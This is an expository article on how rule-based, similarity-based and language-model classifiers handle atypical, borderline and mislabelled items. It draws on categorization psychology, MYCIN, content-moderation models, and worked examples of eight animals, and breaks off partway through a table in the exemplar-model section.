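# Fixed feature sets, learned representations and the classification of atypical cases

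## Features, categories and atypical cases

A classifier assigns an item to one of several categories based on a description of the item. An email filter, for example, classifies messages as "spam" or "not spam". Some classifiers are short lists of rules that a person could apply by hand, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. A designer may fix the description in advance as a list of properties, or a network may learn from examples how to compute one. This choice matters most for unusual items, such as the penguin among birds, or an object that half the experts would put in one category and half in another. Much of the vocabulary for such items comes from experimental psychology of the 1970s.

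### Basic terms

A feature is a measured or judged property of an item that a classifier uses. "Lays eggs" is a feature of an animal, with the value yes or no. The average acceleration of a phone in someone's pocket is a feature with a numerical value.

A fixed feature set is a list of features that a designer chooses before training and that training does not change. For example, a zoologist might decide to describe every animal by whether it flies, whether it lays eggs and whether it weighs under 500 g. Training can change how much each feature counts towards the answer, but it cannot add a new one.

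A learned representation, also called an embedding, consists of the numbers that a trained network computes from raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph. A network might turn each photograph into 512 numbers. Nobody decides beforehand what each number stands for. That results from training, which adjusts the network until the numbers help to produce the right category.

A classifier learns from training data, such as 1,000 photographs of animals, each with a label giving its recorded category. The designer keeps a separate test set, say 200 more photographs, out of training and uses it to measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of answers it gets right. This is called in-distribution accuracy when the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, and out-of-distribution accuracy when they come from a different source, such as a night camera in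 another country. In the second case, the difference between the training and test data is called a distribution shift.

Typicality is how representative an item is of its category. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate it or by computing how close the item is to other members of the category.

### Four kinds of difficult input

An atypical case belongs to a category but resembles few of its other members. Penguins, for example, are birds, but they do not fly or sing, and their wings look like fins.

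An intermediate case is an item that informed people disagree about, or that is about equally close to two categories. In *Lecture 12*, a set of slides for a cognitive science course at the University of Edinburgh, Keller (2025) shows a vessel that could pass for a cup or a bowl. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, gives a different sort of example, edible seaweed. Seaweed has few of the common features of vegetables, but it is not close to meat, fish or fruit either.

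An input may also belong to none of the classifier's categories. For example, a program that sorts photographs of animals into birds and mammals will label a crab as one or the other unless its designer has provided another output.

Finally, a mislabelled item has an error in its record but may itself be ordinary. For example, someone might photograph a robin and click the wrong button, so that the robin enters the training data as a mammal.

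These cases are easy to confuse because in each one the classifier disagrees with the label or has low confidence in its answer. A robin labeled "mammal" looks like an extremely atypical mammal to anyone who sees only the numbers. One practical way to tell the cases apart is to show the item, without its label, to several informed people. If they all agree with the label, the item is a true member of the category and may be an atypical one. If they agree on a different category from the list, the label is probably wrong. If they agree that nothing on the list fits, the item belongs to no known category. If they disagree with one another, the case is intermediate.

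A case can meet one part of the definition of an intermediate case without meeting the other. Zoologists agree that the platypus is a mammal, so by their judgement it is an atypical case. But a description that records little more than egg-laying may place it at least as close to birds as to mammals. Similarly, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho note in the handbook chapter *Categorization and Concepts* that people class whales and dolphins as mammals while crediting them with many features of fish, such as fins and life in the ocean. Anyone who calls a case intermediate therefore needs to say whether the evidence is human disagreement or distance in a particular set of features.

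### Definitions and family resemblance

On the classical view, which goes back to Aristotle, every category is defined by a list of features that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A feature is necessary if every member has it. A set of features is jointly sufficient if anything that has all of them is a member. With yes/no features f₁ to fₙ, where 1 means yes, an item x belongs to the category if and only if f₁(x) = f₂(x) = … = fₙ(x) = 1. As Keller points out, this means that all members are equally good members and that the category has a sharp boundary.

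Definitions of this kind are easy to store, communicate and check, but hard to find. Keller's slides define a teacup as a concrete object that is concave, can hold liquids, has a handle and can be used to drink hot liquids. Chinese teacups may not meet the last two conditions, but without those conditions many bowls would qualify. Noba's example of "a four-legged animal that barks" has a similar problem. Some dogs have three legs, and the chapter's author knew one that lost her bark with age and remained a dog. All dogs breathe and have blood, but so do people. For many everyday categories, nobody has found a definition that includes the atypical members without also including things that don't belong. Scientific definitions only partly avoid this problem. After Pluto was reclassified in 2006, a number of astronomers refused to use the new definition of a planet because they thought it might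 exclude Neptune.

Some categories have definitions. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) gives prime numbers, triangles and grandmothers as examples. A grandmother is defined only as the mother of a parent, but a typical grandmother also has white hair and a rocking chair and bakes cookies. Typicality therefore varies even where membership is all or nothing, so a spread of typicality ratings cannot by itself show that a category has a vague boundary.

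The main alternative to the classical view, family resemblance, takes its name from a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein about games. He observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common but overlap in different respects, as members of a family may share a nose or a walk. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) turned this idea into the testable hypothesis that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of other categories. In two of their six experiments, people listed the attributes of items for which the researchers already had typicality ratings, and the ratings correlated strongly with the overlap in attributes.

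That correlation does not show whether shared attributes cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories with arbitrary features. According to Noba, people learned the items with common features sooner and later rated them as more typical. Items that shared features with another category took longer to learn. Familiarity does not fully explain typicality, since people see rugs every day but still consider them poor examples of furniture.

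Family resemblance can be used to sort items into categories because certain features tend to occur together. Goldstone and colleagues observe that animals that fly also tend to lay eggs and have beaks. An item with some of these features therefore probably has the others, although atypical members are exceptions. Similarity models apply this idea by comparing a new item with a prototype, which is a summary of the category, or with exemplars, which are individual remembered members.

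People classify animals by ancestry as well as appearance, and the evidence on how they weigh the two is mixed. Goldstone and colleagues describe experiments in which people heard about an animal that looked exactly like a raccoon but had the internal organs, parents and offspring of a skunk. They often called it a skunk. Hampton reports an earlier study of his own in which people heard about the offspring of two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third said that it was really a zebra. Hampton suggests that some participants may have believed that a diet could change what a creature is. He also warns that the everyday concepts "bird" and "fish" differ from the biological ones. Anyone who builds an animal classifier has to choose between everyday and biological concepts before collecting labels, because the choice determines the right answer for some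 of the hardest cases.

### Rosch's typicality ratings

The best-known measurements of typicality come from Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. For her 1975 article "Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories" (posted on a Russian website as *Когнитивные представления семантических категорий*), she took the concrete nouns that occurred at least ten times in a large sample of written English and looked for categories that included at least five of these nouns that pictures could represent. Seventeen categories qualified, but she removed seven, for example because the category name was ambiguous or cut across other groupings. The remaining ten were fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. Each had 50 to 60 items, all of which people in an earlier study had produced in response to a category name.

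The analysis covered 209 students, all native speakers of English. They rated every item from 1 (a very good example of their idea of the category) to 7 (a very poor example). The instructions gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own.

When Rosch split the students at random into two halves, the mean ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher in every category. The correlations were .92 or higher between the 131 students who had lived mainly on the west coast of the United States and the 78 from the east coast. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the best-rated item a 1.

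Correlations between group means can be high even when individuals disagree, because averaging removes personal differences. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if the ratings of any two people correlate at r on average, the means of two groups of n people should correlate at nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With n = 104, about half of Rosch's sample, an r of only .25 yields .97. Her figures therefore show that the group ranking is stable, but individuals could still have disagreed considerably. The 95% figure is direct evidence of agreement between individuals, but only about the clearest member of each category.

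The scale also does not separate atypical members from non-members. Rosch told the students to use 7 for a poor fit "or is not a member at all", so a rating near the bottom could mean either. She later ran an experiment to check that her results did not arise merely because people had rejected the poor examples as members. The distinction is usually easy to draw for birds but much harder for furniture. Robins and sparrows are rated as typical and penguins and ostriches as very atypical, but all four are birds.

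### Disagreement about borderline members

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton undergraduates directly about category membership. The students gave yes-or-no answers on 540 pairs of an item and a category name, such as apple and fruit, and answered all 540 again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were, so the typicality ratings and membership judgments came from different people.

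The students agreed with one another about clear cases, such as a chair being furniture and a cucumber not being furniture, and they repeated their own earlier answers. They disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often contradicted what they had said in the first session. According to Noba, people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

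The students' contradictions of their own answers are stronger evidence against the classical view than their disagreements with each other. Disagreement would be consistent with that view if each person had a different sharp definition, but a person with one sharp definition should give the same answer twice. Carelessness would explain some reversals, but careless students should also have changed their answers about chairs and cucumbers.

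Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, propose that someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit calls to mind a handful of considerations and answers according to their balance. For example, an olive is much smaller than an apple, it looks like a green prune, and nobody puts it in a fruit salad. On another day, different considerations come to mind, so the answer may change even if the person's knowledge does not. In a simplified version of their model, a person draws seven clues at random and follows the majority. If 70% of all the available clues favour "yes", the person will answer "yes" about 87% of the time and give different answers on two occasions about 22% of the time. (The match with the figure above is a coincidence of choosing 70%.) The same process produces disagreement between people who share the same stock of clues, which fits McCloskey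 and Glucksberg's finding that the items on which people disagree are also those on which individuals change their answers.

Hampton later reanalysed the 1978 data and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with rated typicality. The curve fits a simple account in which people say "yes" when an item's similarity to the category passes a threshold. Unfamiliar items departed systematically from the curve, as did items whose appearance and underlying nature suggested different answers about membership. Appearance tended to raise typicality ratings, while underlying nature tended to raise the rate of "yes" answers. Low typicality can therefore help identify disputed cases, but it is not a reliable substitute for asking people about membership.

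A single label on a borderline item in training data may record only one person's answer on one day, which is a reason to keep several people's answers where the budget allows.

### Eight animals

The running example will be a small data set that describes eight animals by the three yes/no features of the imaginary zoologist above, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Psychologists often write their materials this way. Goldstone and colleagues reproduce one such table, with nine objects, four features and two categories. Researchers have used it in at least 30 studies, with stimuli ranging from geometric forms to drawings of rocket ships.

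| Animal | Category | Flies | Lays eggs | Weighs under 500 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Bird | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparrow | Bird | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penguin | Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ostrich | Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | Mammal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse | Mammal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Platypus | Mammal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bat | Mammal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The categories follow zoology, and the values describe ordinary adults. "Bat" means one of the common small species, since the largest fruit bats weigh more than 500 g. The robin and the sparrow are the typical birds, while the penguin and the ostrich are atypical. The bat differs from the robin in only one feature. The platypus has the same feature values as the penguin and the ostrich, although it belongs to the other category.

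## Writing rules over a fixed feature set

A rule-based classifier applies written conditions to a fixed list of features. People can read the conditions and trace each answer to the line that produced it. Its mistakes tend to involve items that the author of the rules did not anticipate.

### Conditions, exceptions and scores

For the eight animals, a first attempt might be a single condition: an animal that flies is a bird, and any other animal is a mammal. This classifies five of the eight correctly, but it makes the penguin and the ostrich mammals and the bat a bird. An exception for flying animals that do not lay eggs corrects the bat. A further rule, that any animal that lays eggs and weighs 500 g or more is also a bird, corrects the penguin and the ostrich. But the platypus, which the earlier rules classified correctly, also meets this condition and becomes a bird, so the total is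 seven out of eight.

The result is a rule list, which the classifier goes through from the top until a condition fits:

1. If the animal flies and lays eggs, it is a bird.
2. If the animal lays eggs and weighs 500 g or more, it is a bird.
3. Otherwise, it is a mammal.

The last line is the default. It applies to every animal that fits none of the conditions, including animals the author never considered.

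Another method gives each feature a number of points and compares the total with a threshold. With features f₁ to fₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score of an item x is s(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x), and x is a bird if s(x) is at least t. Suppose laying eggs earns 3 points, flying 1 and weighing under 500 g 1, with a threshold of 3. The robin scores 5, the penguin 3, the bat 2 and the dog 0. The platypus scores 3 and is again the only mistake. Unlike a rule list, a score also shows how clear a case is. The robin is well above the threshold, while the penguin only just reaches it. Hampton's account of how people judge membership has the same form, with similarity in place of the points.

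### How rules fail on unusual items

Someone writing a rule may overlook an exception, for example by writing "flying animals are birds" without thinking of bats. The features are good enough in such a case, and adding one clause to the rule corrects the answer.

Other items have a combination of values that nobody foresaw. Three yes/no features allow eight combinations, and only five occur among the eight animals. The Inaccessible Island rail, a bird of the South Atlantic, has one of the missing combinations: it lays eggs, cannot fly and weighs about 40 g. No condition in the rule list fits it, so the default classifies it as a mammal. The score gives it 4 points, which classifies it as a bird. The shorter rule "animals that lay eggs are birds" also classifies it as a bird. This rule agrees with the rule list on all eight animals, so the table gave the author no evidence for choosing between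 them. Longer feature lists make the problem worse, because n yes/no features allow 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for 20 features.

A feature may also have the wrong value. Suppose an observer watches a robin with an injured wing and records that it does not fly. The robin now has the same description as the rail, so the rule list classifies it as a mammal, while the score drops by one point and still gives the right answer. If the observer instead fails to record that robins lay eggs, the robin's description becomes identical to the bat's, and both classifiers classify it as a mammal. An error in a feature with a large weight is more likely to change the score's answer than an error in one with a small weight. Even if each of 20 features is wrong only 2% of the time, independently of the others, the whole description is right for only about 67% of items (0.98²⁰).

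Finally, two items from different categories may have the same description, as the penguin and the platypus do. No clause that uses only these features can separate them, even though every value is correct.

To find the cause of a mistake, a designer can start by checking the item's recorded values. If they are correct, the designer can then look for items of another category with exactly the same values. If there are none, a better rule over the same features can fix the mistake. If there are some, the designer needs another feature.

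### The accuracy ceiling of a fixed description

Identical descriptions put a limit on accuracy that designers can calculate. Let f(x) be the description of an item x. A classifier that uses only f(x) has to treat all items with the same description alike. Whatever answer it gives for a description d, it can be right no more often than the most common label among items with that description. Averaging over all descriptions gives the ceiling:

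accuracy ≤ Σ_d P(f(x) = d) · max_y P(y | f(x) = d) = E[max_y P(y | f(x))]

Here y runs over the categories, and E is the average over items, weighted by how often each occurs. Choosing among answers at random does not help, since a mixture of answers cannot be right more often than the best answer in it.

The eight animals have five different descriptions. If all eight appear equally often, the robin and the sparrow contribute 2/8 to the highest possible accuracy. The penguin, the ostrich and the platypus contribute 3/8 × 2/3, because they share a description and two of the three are birds. The dog, the mouse and the bat contribute 1/8 each. The total is 7/8, which both the rule list and the score already reach. A million more observations of the same three features would give better estimates of the probabilities but would not separate the platypus from the penguin.

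*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents a method for finding the best possible rule list for a data set. It uses a version of this limit that counts mistakes. In any group of items with identical features, a rule list makes at least as many mistakes as there are items with the less common label. A list that makes only this minimum number of mistakes misclassifies the rarer items. In the table, overall accuracy is 87.5%, but accuracy on platypuses is 0%.

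The ceiling also depends on how common each item is. If platypuses are twice as common as each of the other animals, the ceiling falls to 7/9, or 78%. If they are ten times as common, it rises to 15/17, or 88%, because the best answer for the shared description is now "mammal". But the rule list still gives "bird", so its accuracy drops to 7/17, or 41%. A distribution shift can therefore lower a fixed rule's accuracy far more than it lowers the ceiling of its features.

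The formal literature usually gives the limit as an error rate, the Bayes error, which is one minus the ceiling. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, point out that replacing an input with features computed from it can never lower the Bayes error. Their simplest example is f(x) = |x|. If one category lies at negative values of x and the other at positive values, removing the sign can make them overlap. A feature that loses nothing in one data set may lose a great deal in another. They describe a feature that records only whether a point lies outside a circle. It separates two categories perfectly in one data set, but in another both categories have points inside the circle.

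When people disagree about labels, even a classifier that uses the full input will make some errors. If 60% of people call an olive a fruit, no classifier can correctly predict a randomly chosen person's answer about olives more than 60% of the time, even from a perfect photograph. The minimum error for a classifier that uses a fixed set of features is this unavoidable error plus any error caused by information the features leave out, and better features can reduce only the latter.

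Experiments with different classifiers support the theory. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) compared three classifiers on artificial data in which the categories overlapped by a known amount. When features within a category were unrelated, all three had the same accuracy. When the features were correlated, a small neural network and a statistical classifier that allowed for the correlations had almost identical accuracy, while a classifier that ignored them did worse. *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) found that in most data sets a subset of the features is enough to reach the upper limit, and that adding transformed versions of those features does not raise it. So if several quite different classifiers level off at the same score, the cause is more likely to be the features or labels than the choice of classifier, although the classifiers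 could share a weakness.

A description that allows high accuracy in principle can still produce an inaccurate classifier when data is limited. With unlimited data there would be no reason to shorten a description, but Rimanic and colleagues found that with limited data the benefits of a well-chosen transformation can far outweigh the loss of information. For example, a photograph allows higher accuracy in principle than three yes/no features, but eight photographs may be too few to learn anything useful from.

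### Bleggs and rubes

Two classifiers that use the same features can still give different answers, especially about items with mixed features. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, illustrates this in *Neural Categories* (2008) with an imaginary factory that sorts two kinds of object. A typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium. The task is to predict an object's unchecked features from those a worker can see.

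Yudkowsky compares two small networks. The first connects every feature directly to every other and has no unit for the category. The second connects each feature only to a central unit, which stands for "blegg or rube". Given a furred, egg-shaped object that is reddish purple, the first network predicts that the object glows and contains vanadium. The second would predict the same, since two of the three visible features favour "blegg".

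The two networks make different predictions if red objects never glow but red furred objects otherwise have the usual features of a blegg. In this example, which uses invented numbers, +1 stands for the blegg value of a feature and −1 for the rube value. For a red, furred, egg-shaped object, the central unit adds up −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, which means "blegg", so its network predicts both a glow and vanadium. In the other network, the connection between colour and glow has strength 4, the connection between texture and metal has strength 2, and every other connection has strength 1. The visible features then give −4 + 1 + 1 = −2 for the glow and −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 for the metal. The connection between glow and metal moves each total one point towards zero but does not change its sign, so this network correctly predicts vanadium and no glow.

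The extra accuracy requires more connections. Connecting five features directly to each other takes ten connections, while connecting them to a central unit takes five. For 100 features, the totals are 4,950 and 100. Yudkowsky thinks the direct connections are seldom worth it because few animals are halfway between a cat and a dog. This assumption that intermediate cases are rare is reasonable for cats and dogs but weaker for the olives and bookends of the previous section.

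Neither network easily handles another of his examples. Suppose that sea-blue colour or a spheroid shape alone is strong evidence of vanadium, but the two together always mean palladium. Two positive weights cannot add up to a negative total, so the network needs an extra unit for the combination, which is in effect a new feature.

### Where new features come from

Psychologists have debated whether people also need new features or only learn to combine and weigh those they already have. Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998), in *The development of features in object concepts*, argue that any fixed set has one of two problems. Features that are directly useful for one task cannot describe everything a later task may require. The paper cites a model of reading that builds the letter A from two diagonal bars and a horizontal one. These bars work well for letters but are awkward for telling one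 ellipse from another. Very small features, such as pixels, can describe any picture but do not capture regularities such as symmetry. Schyns and colleagues thought that extracting useful features from pixels was logically possible but not feasible. They wrote before networks trained on pixels became good at sorting photographs.

A well-chosen feature can also make a complicated rule simple. The standard example is XOR, which puts the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one category and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other. No weighted score with a threshold t can separate these categories. To accept (1, 0) and (0, 1), both weights would have to be at least t, and to reject (0, 0), t would have to be positive. The pair (1, 1) would then score at least 2t and be accepted too. Schyns and colleagues add a third feature that is 1 when the two numbers are the same, so a single condition on this feature is enough.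 The new feature makes the rule easier to write but doesn't raise the maximum accuracy, which was already 100% because the four pairs have different descriptions.

The main evidence Schyns and colleagues give comes from an experiment by Schyns and Rodet with pictures of invented "Martian cells". Cells in category X contained a blob of one shape, x, and cells in category Y contained a blob of another shape, y. Cells in category XY contained both, side by side. All the cells also had irrelevant blobs. One group of people learned X, then Y, then XY, and another group learned XY first. Both groups learned to classify all three kinds reliably, so everyone could see x and y. The researchers then showed them cells that contained x and y, but apart. People who had learned X and Y first put these cells in XY. People who had started with XY put them in X or in Y. Schyns and colleagues conclude that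 the first group saw XY as two features and the second group saw it as a single shape.

In experiments by Schyns and Murphy, people learned categories of lumpy "Martian rocks". Before training, they agreed little about how to divide a rock into parts, but afterward they tended to outline the parts that distinguished the categories. Schyns and colleagues argue that attention to existing features could explain this only if people already had an implausibly large stock of features.

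These results do not prove that anyone created a feature. Both groups in the cell experiment may already have had a feature for "touching", with only the people who started with XY giving it any weight. Schyns and colleagues admit that, in a person's behaviour, a feature that does not exist looks the same as an existing feature with a weight of zero. The evidence therefore has to be indirect.

Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, object that the claim of "nonderivable" new features is unclear, and they distinguish three possible meanings. The first is that nothing can compute the new feature from the old ones. They call this absurd, because anything people see must be computed from the output of early visual processing. The second is that the new feature is not a weighted sum of old ones, as with XOR. They accept this but find it unremarkable, since ordinary multilayer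 neural networks learn such features. The third is that the new feature is an abstract property such as "square". The visual system can compute squareness from retinal activity, but no list of retinal patterns defines it, because a pattern not on the list might also be a square. They consider this the interesting claim and write that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown how such properties are discovered.

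In their reply, published with the article, Schyns and colleagues distinguish between building a feature out of other features and cutting one directly out of unstructured material. Their analogy is a Martian whose visual system is like dough. If a teddy bear leaves an imprint in the dough, the Martian can cut around the outline and keep the whole bear as one feature, without having features for ears or paws. They likewise treat pixels as material for features, not as features. Their answer on abstract properties is that a system that favours long, straight outlines will respond more strongly to a square than to a circle of the same area, even without a detector for squares. They concede that this does not settle the question.

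Schyns and colleagues also describe a device built by Gordon Pask in the 1950s, in which electric currents grew metal threads between electrodes in a solution of metal salts. Within half a day, the threads could become sensitive to sound or to a magnetic field, and with more time the device could tell 50 cycles per second from 100. They take this as proof that a system can come to represent things that it could not represent before. But the device did so by growing a new sensor rather than by computing something new from an old description.

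For a classifier, this difference matters more than the dispute about human vision. Nothing computed from the three features of the eight animals can separate the platypus from the penguin, but a new measurement can, such as whether the mother produces milk. Given a photograph, a network could also compute a feature that responds to fur. In Hummel and Kellman's terms this would be an unremarkable new feature, but it would be enough to classify the platypus correctly.

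### MYCIN and the cost of exceptions

An expert system is a program intended to embody an expert's knowledge of a field, often as a large collection of rules. In a 1984 lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy called most of these programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually give no sign when they reach their limits.

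McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Users answered its questions about symptoms, laboratory tests and suspected bacteria with single words or standard phrases. Each rule had a pattern and an action, and MYCIN carried out the action if the pattern matched the facts entered so far. Otherwise, it tried another rule. According to McCarthy, when people used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

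If a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy writes that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die long before then. Cholera causes severe diarrhoea, which must be treated separately. The missing advice was more than a forgotten clause, because MYCIN could not represent illness, death or individual patients to compare, and so had no way of representing the danger.

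When a user named a bacterium that MYCIN did not have on file, it replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy considered this stubborn, but the doctor could at least see that something was wrong. The cholera case was more dangerous because the program accepted every word and then gave a confident answer. McCarthy adds that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. He reports no harm to a patient, and others told him that the program would be fine to sell if someone kept it up to date.

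Keeping such a program up to date takes a lot of work. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy considers a database of facts about which things can fly. Birds can, except for penguins, ostriches and birds that have lost certain feathers, and there may be exceptions to the exceptions. Writing a rule for every kind of object would make the database very large. He proposes a form of logic in which general statements hold unless a listed exception applies. Someone can then add an exception without rewriting what is already there, but somebody still has to think of it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the team that built MYCIN, describes engineers helping experts to build a system that other people use. A doctor who sees an unusual patient therefore usually cannot write the missing rule.

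When a program searches for the rules, rare exceptions face another obstacle. The method in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of items misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty for each rule. Removing a rule saves λ and can spoil no more than the answers that the rule got right. Every rule in the best list must therefore correctly classify at least a share λ of the data. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 animals, that is 100 animals. If only 40 of them are platypuses, a rule that applies only to platypuses is not worth its penalty, even if it is never wrong.

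The penalty keeps the list short enough to read and prevents the program from writing a special rule for every mislabelled robin. But it treats all mistakes as equally serious. Even if cholera is rare among a hospital's patients, a missing rule about it can do more harm than a hundred mistakes elsewhere. A designer who knows of such a case has to add the rule by hand or give the mistake a larger weight.

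### Written policies applied by language models

A newer kind of classifier combines a written rule with a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text. Online platforms use such classifiers for content moderation, to decide which posts break their rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P. The model receives an instruction, the policy and the content as a single input. The designer decides what the policy says, as with a rule list, but training determines how the model applies a word such as "harassment" to a particular post.

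The policies look much like rule lists. Each policy written for *CoPE* (2025), a small language model for labelling content, has a definition, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples. A designer can add an exception by writing a sentence, without measuring a new feature. But the effects are harder to predict than with the rule list for animals, where anyone can work out which answers a new line will change. A new sentence in a policy may also change how the model interprets the sentences around it, so the designer has to rerun the model on a set of test posts.

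The limit on accuracy is usually higher too, because the model reads the whole post. A rule that checks only for a particular insult treats two posts containing it the same, even if one of them quotes the insult to complain about it. The model still can't distinguish posts with identical text unless it also receives some context. For example, "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends. The *CoPE* policies avoid this problem by covering only subjects where the decision depends on the meaning of the text.

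Human disagreement is a further limit. *CoPE*'s training method uses competing definitions of the same issue, and it works only with policies that people apply almost identically. People must agree with each other at an F1 score of at least 0.9. F1 combines precision, the share of items given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of items deserving a label that receive it. A policy that produces many intermediate cases is unlikely to meet this standard, so good results with this method would be weak evidence about such cases.

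OpenAI has released two models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company recommends them for subjects that are too subtle for smaller classifiers, for platforms with too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where an explanation matters more than speed. According to the technology news site TechInformed, OpenAI found that they beat its larger gpt-5-thinking model on an internal test with several policies. But OpenAI said that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

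*Case as Judge* (2026) gives figures for separate levels of risk. It tests CaseLaw, a system that needs no training of its own and interprets posts with the help of cases, keeping this interpretation separate from the policy that assigns a risk level. The test data, called MFO-RedNotes, has four levels. The researchers measured performance under the original policy and again after changing the policy, which gave some posts a different correct label. After the change, CaseLaw's results were as follows:

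| Risk level | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Low | 79.9% | 74.1% |
| Mid | 80.4% | 85.4% |
| High | 84.4% | 83.8% |

The low and middle levels are the closest this test has to borderline items, and the results for them are mostly worse. About one in four low-risk posts received a different label. The pattern was the same under the original policy, where the published averages imply a recall of about 79% for the low and middle levels together, compared with 89% for the safe and high levels. This is only indirect evidence about intermediate cases, because people may fully agree that a given post is low-risk.

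Changing the policy lowered CaseLaw's average precision from 84.6% to 82.9% and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. The comparison systems lost more, and CaseLaw's lead over the best of them grew from 1.5–11.8 percentage points to 10.7–18.7. *Case as Judge* attributes the larger losses to narrow exemptions, which change a post's correct label without changing its content. In a rule list, a new exemption applies to every item that meets its conditions, but a language model may have the exemption in its input and still label the post as before.

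## Classifying by similarity to prototypes or stored examples

A similarity-based classifier needs only some labelled birds and mammals and a way to measure how much a new animal differs from them, whereas the author of a rule list must state in advance what makes something a bird. Psychologists developed the two main kinds, prototype models and exemplar models, to explain how people sort things, and computer scientists use close relatives of both. With the same features, neither kind can exceed the accuracy ceiling described in the previous section, but both can fall below it, depending on how they measure similarity.

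### The nearest average

A prototype classifier stores one point for each category and gives a new item the label of the nearest point. The point is usually the average of the category's members, although some models use the most common value of each feature instead. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches. The most common length is 3 inches and the average is 4 inches, so the atypical lizard affects only the average.

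Suppose a designer trains a prototype classifier on seven of the eight animals and keeps the bat for the test. In the order flies, lays eggs, weighs under 500 g, the four birds average (0.5, 1, 0.5) and the three mammals average (0, 1/3, 1/3). The bat is (1, 0, 1). The city-block distance between two points is the sum of their differences on each feature:

bat to bird average: |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 1| + |1 − 0.5| = 2

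bat to mammal average: |1 − 0| + |0 − 1/3| + |1 − 1/3| = 2

The result is an exact tie, and the classifier can only guess.

The bird average also falls halfway between the two kinds of bird in the table, light ones that fly and heavy ones that don't, and matches neither. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky notes in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* that averaging loses information about which feature values occur together. Giving a category several prototypes, such as one for small flying birds and one for large flightless ones, keeps some of this information. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms apply a model of this kind to data on human learning in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*. If every member has its own prototype, the result is an exemplar model.

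### The generalized context model

The best-known exemplar model is the generalized context model, which Nosofsky developed from a 1978 model by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), a chapter about it, people represent the category "birds" by storing individual examples in memory. The model classifies a new item x in three steps. It first computes the distance from x to each stored example y, with a weight w_k for each feature k:

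d(x, y) = Σ_k w_k |x_k − y_k|

It then turns each distance into a similarity, which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance grows:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

Finally, it adds up the similarities to the members of a category A and divides by the similarities to all stored examples:

P(A | x) = Σ_{y in A} s(x, y) / Σ_{all y} s(x, y)

The sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With c = 1 and a weight of 1 on every feature, each difference between two animals multiplies their similarity by about 0.37. One stored animal at distance 1 therefore counts for slightly more than seven at distance 3. This helps with atypical members. An emu can be classified as a bird because it resembles a single stored ostrich, even if it has little in common with most birds.

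The table shows the calculation for the bat with equal weights and with weights of 0.5 for flying, 2 for laying eggs and 0.5 for weighing under 500 g. In both cases, c = 1.

| Stored animal | Distance, equal weights | Similarity | Distance, unequal weights | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.368 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 0.368 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Penguin | 3 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.050 |
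| Ostrich | 3 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.050 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.368 |
| Mouse | 1 | 0.368 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| Platypus | 3 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.050 |

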